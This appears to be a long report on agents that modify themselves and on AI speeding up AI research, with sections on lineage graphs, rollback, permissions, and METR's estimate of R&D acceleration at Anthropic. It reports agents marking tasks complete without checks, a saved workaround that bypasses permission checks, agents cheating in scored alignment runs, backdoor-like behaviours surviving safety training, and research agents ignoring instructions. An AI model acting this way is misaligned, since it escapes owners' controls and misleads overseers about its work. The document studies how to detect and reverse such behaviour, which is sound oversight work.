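Khan and Kumar K S used their prototype to measure how often a coding agent finishes without checking its work. They studied 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and 893 episodes changed code. An estimated 23.4% of those 893 ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do lists as complete after editing files, and for 57.8% of them no check ran between the edit and the completion.

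The estimate relies on rules that sort the agent's actions into checks and other work. The rules labelled 25.1% of episodes as unchecked. One of the researchers then inspected 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unchecked" labels and 29 of the "checked" labels were right. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%

An early version of the rules had given 42.1%, mainly because it missed informal checks. The agent usually checked its work by running the changed program or looking at it in a browser, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of its checks.

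The sample covers one developer and one product, and the work was ordinary programming rather than self-modification. An episode counts as "checked" if a check ran, even if the check failed. The developer may also have tested some of the "unchecked" code by hand. The figure of about one in four is therefore rough and applies only to this developer's sessions. The finding still matters for agents that learn from their work, because they could save lessons from work that nobody checked. A change record should leave the evidence entry visibly empty when no check was run, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a finished task for a tested one.

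### From records to a lineage graph

Records that list their sources can be joined into a lineage graph. Each node is one version of a skill, memory, harness or model, and an arrow from A to B means that A was used to make B. According to Gong and colleagues, the arrows should cover direct reuse, training data, model merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Three proposed measures describe how far a problem has spread. Reach is the number of affected descendants, depth is how many steps the effect extends from its source, and delay is how long the effect goes undetected. Suppose the agent uses the workaround skill to write a memory and a deployment skill, then builds a release skill on the deployment skill. If all three descendants bypass permissions, the reach is three and the depth is two.

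An arrow in the graph shows only that the effect could have passed along it. For example, the agent may have had the workaround skill loaded while it wrote an unrelated skill for formatting dates. Testing each descendant shows whether the effect reached it, and the graph should distinguish descendants that passed from those that are untested or no longer available.

Software has to record links between sessions as they arise, because guessing them later works badly. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had written. A simple rule that linked two sessions if one started within 10 minutes of the other's end found only six of these pairs. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. The researchers matched files by location, not content, so some of the 24 links may be false, but the gaps are long enough to make timing a poor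 guide.

### Replaying a run from its log

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that works out an agent's current state entirely from a log, by applying the logged events in order. Every rule, tool call, model response and result is an event in this log, which only grows. Each event names who or what produced it and usually points to the event that caused it. If the agent changes one of its own rules, the system adds that change to the log as another event.

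This design allows three operations:

- Replay rebuilds the agent's state at any earlier point. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so ActiveGraph reuses the recorded answers instead of calling the model again. In strict mode it also re-runs the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log.
- A fork copies the log up to a chosen event and continues from there under different conditions. If a run has 200 steps and the fork starts at step 150, only the later steps need new model calls.
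- A diff lists the objects and relations that differ between the original run and the fork.

A good way for an owner to look for the skill's effects would be to fork the coding agent's run just before it saved the workaround, let the fork continue without the skill, and compare the results. The owner would need more than one fork, because the continuation uses fresh model calls and some differences would arise by chance.

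Forking also can't remove one bad change without losing the useful things the agent learned after it. Deleting only the event that saved the workaround would leave in place later skills that depend on the workaround.

Nakajima demonstrates the record-keeping on an investment-research example with 671 events and 103 model calls. A reader can trace each claim to the call that produced it. The example runs on recorded responses, and Nakajima leaves building and testing a self-improving agent to future work. The system cannot yet shorten old logs, so replaying a very long run means going through all of it.

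### Why restoring a file may not restore behaviour

An agent's parts influence one another, so undoing a change in one part can leave its effects in another. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers and estimates how hard each is to oversee:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one. All four run from 0 to 1.

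| Layer | Ease of observing, o | Ease of reversing, r | Difficulty of oversight, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training of the model | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Later training in how to behave | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as a file on the agent's role | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Changes to the parameters during use | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to illustrate how a layer can change constantly and still be easy to oversee. Anyone can read and restore a self-description, but a reviewer who reads a memory can't tell how much it will affect later decisions. The scheme has no separate layer for the harness.

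Editing an agent's self-description changes what the agent does, which changes what it remembers. Restoring the earlier description leaves those memories in place, a danger Tallam calls a ratchet. The longer the owner waits to restore it, the more such effects build up.

Tallam tested this on an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be concise and decisive. While the edited version was active, the agent received messages from a user who valued speed, and it could save them as memories. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model gave two scores, each from 1 to 7, to the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause.

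| Version of the agent | Decisive style | Fit with its current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived the restoration was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the change in style remained, although the visible file was back to its original wording. The reversal clearly failed, but the evidence comes from five tasks and one family of models.

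The cause is also less certain than one might infer from the number. The user explicitly asked for quick answers with few caveats, and in one message told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent with the original description might have saved the same messages and changed in the same way. The experiment didn't test such an agent, so although it shows that memories can outweigh a restored description, it doesn't establish that the edited description caused those memories.

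Tallam's second experiment compared 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without using a model as judge. Again, the answers remained well away from the originals after the description was restored. The measured difference in meaning was on average 78% to 80% as large as before the restoration. But the "memories" were 50 short technical questions and answers written in advance, so it is hard to see how they could carry the effect of the edit. Tallam acknowledges that simply adding text to the prompt may explain the result.

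In both experiments the model's parameters stayed fixed, so clearing the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting point. The description, memories and skills should therefore be saved as one version and restored together.

### Removing the saved workaround

Restoring a complete earlier version is simplest if the owner finds the workaround within hours. After a few months it would also discard many useful lessons, so the owner may prefer to remove only the workaround and what came from it. With a lineage graph, that could go as follows:

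1. Stop the agent from saving anything new, so that the problem doesn't spread during the search.
2. Delete the skill, and block its command in the permission settings.
3. Follow the arrows from the skill to every memory, later skill and set of training data that used it.
4. Test whether each descendant still bypasses permission checks.
5. Delete or repair the descendants that fail, then run the same tests on the whole agent.

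In the earlier example, the search would lead to the memory, the deployment skill and the release skill. A text search for the command would miss the memory if it contained only the fact that the protected folder is writable during tests. Blocking the original names missed the copies in Wu and colleagues' experiment in the same way. The deployment skill may be worth keeping without the step that uses the workaround. If someone has selected the agent's transcripts for training a new model, they should remove the affected ones before training starts.

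The search can fail if the agent has rewritten its notes without recording their sources. Gong and colleagues warn that summarising and rewriting can hide where an item came from, and that deleting everything connected to a bad item may remove useful abilities. They point to MemTX, a system that separates storing a memory from deciding to rely on it and records what each memory depends on. An agent built this way could keep a doubtful memory for investigation without acting on it.

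If the agent bypasses a permission check again after the clean-up, the search may have missed something, or the agent may have rediscovered the workaround because the same test still fails and the same gate still rewards a pass. Giving the task to a copy that never had the skill would help the owner tell which happened. If the copy also finds the workaround, deleting more files won't solve the problem, and the owner needs to change the gate or the permissions.

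### Who holds the permissions afterwards

When an owner replaces, copies or restores an agent, its permissions may not be updated to match. If the new version starts before the old one loses access, both can act. Restoring last month's version may bring back last month's permissions, including any the owner has since withdrawn. A spending limit could also reset to its full amount.

Zhu and Wang propose that a record outside the agent should hold the permissions and treat every version as a new holder, even if its code is identical to an old one. Their rules cover four events:

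- Replacement. One indivisible step switches off the old version and switches on the new one, so the two never hold the same permissions at once.
- Copying. The original loses its permissions, and the copies divide what remained. In the prototype, only one copy can receive each kind of permission.
- Restoration. The restored version needs fresh approval. It can't reuse its old permissions, and money already spent stays spent.
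- Withdrawal. If the owner revokes a version, every version descended from it loses its permissions too. A copy that was offline at the time is refused at its next attempt to act.

For a budget B, the rule is

(amount spent by all versions so far) + (amount still available to active versions) ≤ B

In one test, an agent with a budget of 100 units had spent 25 before it was copied, which left 75 for the copies to share. In another, an agent had spent 90, and its replacement could spend only the remaining 10.

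Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold if every protected action goes through the outside record and nobody can forge an entry. They also tested a prototype on 32 cases, and it decided all of them correctly, allowing 14 and blocking 18. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right, but missed the case of two copies that each receive the full budget. A rule that refused any changed agent blocked all 18 bad cases but also all 14 legitimate ones. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and the system always recovered with exactly one active version.

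The researchers wrote the cases themselves to expose the problem, so the perfect score shows that the prototype follows its own rules, not that it would cope with real attacks. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a request, which a real system would need to do. The researchers connected it to the Darwin Gödel Machine as well, but they made only one prepared edit with that system's editing tool and did not run its search. The prototype let the edited agent act and refused the old one.

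These rules would stop a restored coding agent from regaining permissions its owner had withdrawn, but they would not prevent the workaround if its command reaches the protected folder without going through the outside record.

### What rollback can and cannot reverse

The table compares how an owner can reverse a change in each part of the agent.

| Part | How to reverse a change | What may remain |
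|---|---|---|
| Stored assets | Delete the item or restore its earlier version | Copies, and memories or skills built on it |
| Harness | Restore the earlier code and restart the agent | Assets that the agent saved while the changed code was running |
| Model parameters | Put an earlier saved model back into service | Other models trained on the changed model's outputs |

Restoring an earlier harness can cause problems, because the old code may have to work with memories and skills that newer code produced.

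A company that has kept the earlier file can easily restore a model's parameters as a whole, but correcting them selectively is very hard. Gong and colleagues explain that an unsafe effect may be spread across many parameters, so removing it can damage useful abilities or leave traces behind. Further training does not reliably fix the problem either. They cite an experiment in which hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training. They also cite evidence that a model can pass on a trait through training data that never openly expresses it, so reading the data may not reveal which later models are affected.

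None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done in the world, such as sending an email. ActiveGraph can replay its record of a tool call without repeating the call, but Nakajima notes that the first call still had its effect. Zhu and Wang likewise exclude completed physical actions from their guarantee. If the coding agent used the workaround to overwrite a customer's file, the owner needs a backup to restore it. For a mistaken payment, the owner would have to ask for the money back. Change records can help if they also list the outside actions the agent took while each change was active, so the owner knows which files and payments to check.

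## How much of AI development is done by AI

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, and the records kept for one agent's skills and memories don't cover that work. AI's share of the work depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Reported figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Anthropic: over 80% of merged code in May 2026. Google: 75% of new code | Code that a model wrote | Who decided what to build, and how much it mattered |
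| Share of research "led" | Anthropic: 26% in August 2026 | Work that Claude leads under human supervision | How important the work was |
| Agent working time | OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per eight hours of human labour | How long agents run | Whether they achieved anything |
| Rate of capability gain | Anthropic: 1.9 times the earlier rate | How fast new models' test scores rise | Why they rise, and progress on work that is hard to grade |

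### What the companies count

**Code.** In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote most of the code that the company merged into its shared programs. Engineers may still do most of the thinking. If an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps failing and then asks Claude for a 50-line fix, Claude has written all of the code. The figures also don't show that Anthropic is further along than Google, since the two companies may count differently and much of Google's software has nothing to do with building AI models.

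Anthropic's figure for research led by AI was 26%, up from under 1% in February. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as research that Claude does from end to end while people supervise. This is a better measure than AI's share of code, but it could greatly overstate Claude's contribution to progress if Claude mostly leads routine experiments.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. Models can rate their own output generously, as Asadolahi and colleagues found with factual questions. If the same models rated both months in the same way, any leniency would have affected both, so the rise between the months is more informative than the level in either one.

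In an older survey, from August 2025, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers about their work. They estimated that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). This figure is only roughly comparable with the 26% because it is the engineers' own estimate of what they could hand over.

OpenAI's ratio measures working time, so an agent that spends all night repeating a failed experiment adds as much to it as one that spends the night finding a serious bug. One person can also run several agents at once, so agent time can exceed human time even when people make every important decision. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely do high-level planning, which suggests that they spend most of this time carrying out plans that people made.

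Individual success stories are harder to assess. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They also point out that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks.

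### From more code to more research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat until 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

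Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to work out what the extra code implies about research. If each project still needed the same amount of code, eight times the code would mean eight times as many projects. But code has become cheap, so researchers probably write more of it for each project. A common way to model this in economics is

research output ∝ Cᵃ · R¹⁻ᵃ

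where C is the amount of code, R is everything else that a researcher does, and a is the share of working time that goes into coding. For example, if a is 0.4 and R stays the same, eight times the code multiplies research output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If Claude's code is so wordy that four lines do the work of one old line, the real increase in code is only twofold and research output rises by a factor of about 1.3.

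Kwa concludes that the gain from coding agents is above 2 in every standard model, if a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported half that a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5.

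METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into answering. Individual gains also don't add up to an equal gain for the company. If experiments have to wait for computing power, writing them faster only makes the queue longer. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own previous research showing that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

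*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly disputes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Its rough guess was that AI helped as much as having the staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Redwood had low confidence in these numbers, but they show how far an informed outside estimate can fall below what employees report.

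### METR's study of Anthropic

The rate at which models improve is a better guide, because it measures what the research produced. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees.

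The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the information it could see. That information included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, improvements in algorithms over time, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with clear tests for success.

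The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's original index assumes that

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all the scores together gives a value of C_m for each model. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, and the method still works after older benchmarks have become too easy.

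The slope of a line fitted to these values over time gives the rate of improvement in points per year. The acceleration is the rate since October 2025 divided by the rate before it. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic's progress in one year at the new rate is about equal to its progress in two years at the earlier rate.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, lower than METR's, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Estimates based only on released models therefore miss some of the acceleration.

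The result also depends on where the line bends. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate is so high because a single strong model dominates the short period after the bend. METR had more models, so its estimate should be less sensitive to any one of them.

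### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A new training method can speed up AI progress even if people do all the research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is doing more of the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

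METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began in about October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI contributing to it.

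METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. On this simple reading, AI is responsible for 40% of the present pace (0.8 out of 2), and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without it. If the pace has really risen only to 1.4, the same 80% share would add 0.32 to the old pace.

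AI contributes to AI development mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI had not yet made a highly significant contribution on its own to the most important stages of training. However, Anthropic's staff described early signs of such contributions in several parts of the process, and METR expects autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon.

One researcher quoted by Rodriguez said the team had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still supplied the ideas and recognised which results were promising, but with Claude they could test many more ideas.

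### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report, and did so extensively. METR had submitted about 100 pages. The public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it.

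Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

The safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders get a conclusion and little of the case for it. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so another expert could have read it differently. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

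METR's independence therefore matters a lot. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it model access and usage credits. METR needs the companies' cooperation to do studies like this one, but it publicly contradicted Anthropic.

The disagreement was over a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its own safety framework calls for further steps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible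 that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is technically accurate but misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line.

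McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks of how fast it was progressing. According to Rodriguez, the company said soon afterwards, in a filing for its stock-market launch, that it had crossed the line.

### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted across a jump looks steeper, even though the jump doesn't make later progress any faster. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4.

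Anthropic's own data gives this reading some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully settle the matter, because computing power could grow steadily over several years and still produce a sudden jump when a company puts much more of it into one model.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair defence of METR, but it gives outsiders no new reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4, because they can't examine the other evidence.

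The estimate also falls, to 1.4, when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but found it convincing.

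| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Released and unreleased Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | The index without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
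| Ord | 1.4 | Anthropic's scores, treating Mythos as a one-off jump |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different ways of analysing the benchmarks |

Every estimate in the table is above 1, so the main disagreement is about how far above. The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in fitting the index. METR's overall range is wider because it also allows for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

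METR says its estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated practical progress. For example, scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

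METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### What agents achieve without a researcher

METR measured what Anthropic's researchers and models achieve together. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do research alone, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's result as they would a conference submission.

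They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for experiments, its own virtual computer and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to the original authors' own, but both papers were clear rejections.

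| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, then never fundamentally changed course. They finished with time left and had spent less than half of the $3,000, although the papers had not met their own standards.

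The agents submitted drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored instructions on how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so neither submission met the conference's formal requirements.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. A fault in OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

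Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Many human researchers also fail to meet NeurIPS's standard. Both models are older than the internal models used for the latest part of METR's estimate, so the results may understate what Anthropic's best agents could do in October.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

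### Research that a program can score

Agents do much better when a program can score their results. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents beat human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In another, agents looked for ways to improve the training of a strong model supervised by a weaker one, and did better than people who had spent a limited time on the problem. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, but the agents could measure their progress by the strong model's performance.

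Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which it tested in August 2026, are agents that look for ways to improve how other models behave. A company can run hundreds of such attempts in parallel, far more than its staff could do by hand, but it then has to rely on their scores to judge which ones worked. Anthropic caught agents cheating in only a small share of its runs, but picking the highest-scoring runs can select the ones in which agents cheated, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment.

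A good score is weaker evidence of success in alignment than in engineering. Engineers can check whether a training method is faster by timing it, but a model that behaves well on a set of test questions may still behave badly in situations the questions don't cover.

### How AI can speed up research it cannot do alone

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Six go into writing code and running experiments, and four into choosing the question, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI cuts the six weeks to one, the project takes five weeks, which is twice as fast, although people still make every important decision. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k, the whole project speeds up by

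1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.6 and k = 6, this gives 2. The same agent working alone might produce a paper like the ones Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. The agent would do the engineering well, but nobody would stop it from testing the idea on a tiny dataset.

These numbers are made up, but they show why METR's results and the shadow evaluations don't conflict. An experienced researcher supervising the agents could also correct many of their mistakes in a few minutes, for example by telling an agent to use a real dataset, drop a hopeless approach or spend the rest of its budget, so a little human judgement may be enough to make several days of agent work useful.

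The type of task matters as well. METR's estimate mostly reflects progress on tasks with clear answers, where both the agents doing the research and the models they help build can be scored automatically. The questions in the shadow evaluations were deliberately chosen because they can't be scored this way.

Even if the coding and experiments in this example took no time, the four weeks of human judgement would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast. Going faster than that would require AI to help with the judgement too.

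AI may be able to do that without becoming a good independent researcher. When experiments take few resources, a team can try ten ideas instead of arguing about which is best, so choosing well matters less. But the team must be able to tell which ideas worked, and both agents in the shadow evaluations struggled to do this. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which should show whether agents' judgement is improving along with their engineering.

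## Expectations of fully autonomous self-improvement compared with the record

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because its researchers work with AI. People disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. According to Mint, some leading AI companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously.

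### One announcement, opposite headlines

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. The announcement could have justified a headline saying that AI was already building its successor, or one saying that it could not yet do so.

The announcement was not really new under the broad definition, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun points out. AI had not yet improved itself at all under the strict definition. People supervise the work that Claude leads, so that work would not be fully autonomous even if Claude led 100% of it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, focused more on the trend in Anthropic's figures and saw research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous".

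Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. Ball recently joined OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in this debate, but his reading fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists people.

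The strict definition is clearer, but it is a poor warning sign because development could speed up a great deal while people still direct every step. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility. Whether people still direct the work is a separate question from whether the speed-up reinforces itself.

### Who does each part of the work

The table compares the strict definition with what companies and outside researchers have documented.

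| Step | Fully autonomous self-improvement | The record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | AI decides what to work on | People decide |
| Proposing changes | AI supplies the ideas | Both do, and people usually choose among them |
| Running experiments | AI does this unsupervised | AI does much of it, usually under supervision |
| Judging results | AI decides which results to trust | Programs score tasks with clear answers; people judge the rest |
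| Approving training and release | AI starts the training run and deploys the new model | People, in the cases with any public detail |

AI's role is largest in the middle of the table, and it has also grown in choosing what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than directing all of it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations began with sensible ideas, then settled for weak tests of them.

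Judging results may be the hardest step to hand over to AI systems. Business Standard reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, identified two barriers to fully autonomous self-improvement. AI systems lack good models of how their actions affect a complicated world, and they often have no reliable way to check whether a new solution is better. Tests can provide that check for code, as proofs can for mathematics.

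There is little evidence for the last row. Google's staff decide whether to use AlphaEvolve's results and train the next Gemini, and The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic still control the process. Neither account explains who can stop a training run or how closely that person examines the AI's work before approving it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, show that this need not happen even if AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

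They ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Their condition is

r · u · c > 1

The three factors follow one improvement around the loop:

- u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computing power.
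- c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The product is roughly how many further points of capability one extra point eventually brings. If it is below one, each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5. The loop would therefore sustain itself if u were above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point better would have to make research about 15% more productive.

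To estimate the actual value of u, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. This gives

u = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

When u is 9%, each point adds only slightly more than half a point. The true value is probably lower, because the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and research requires more than people's work.

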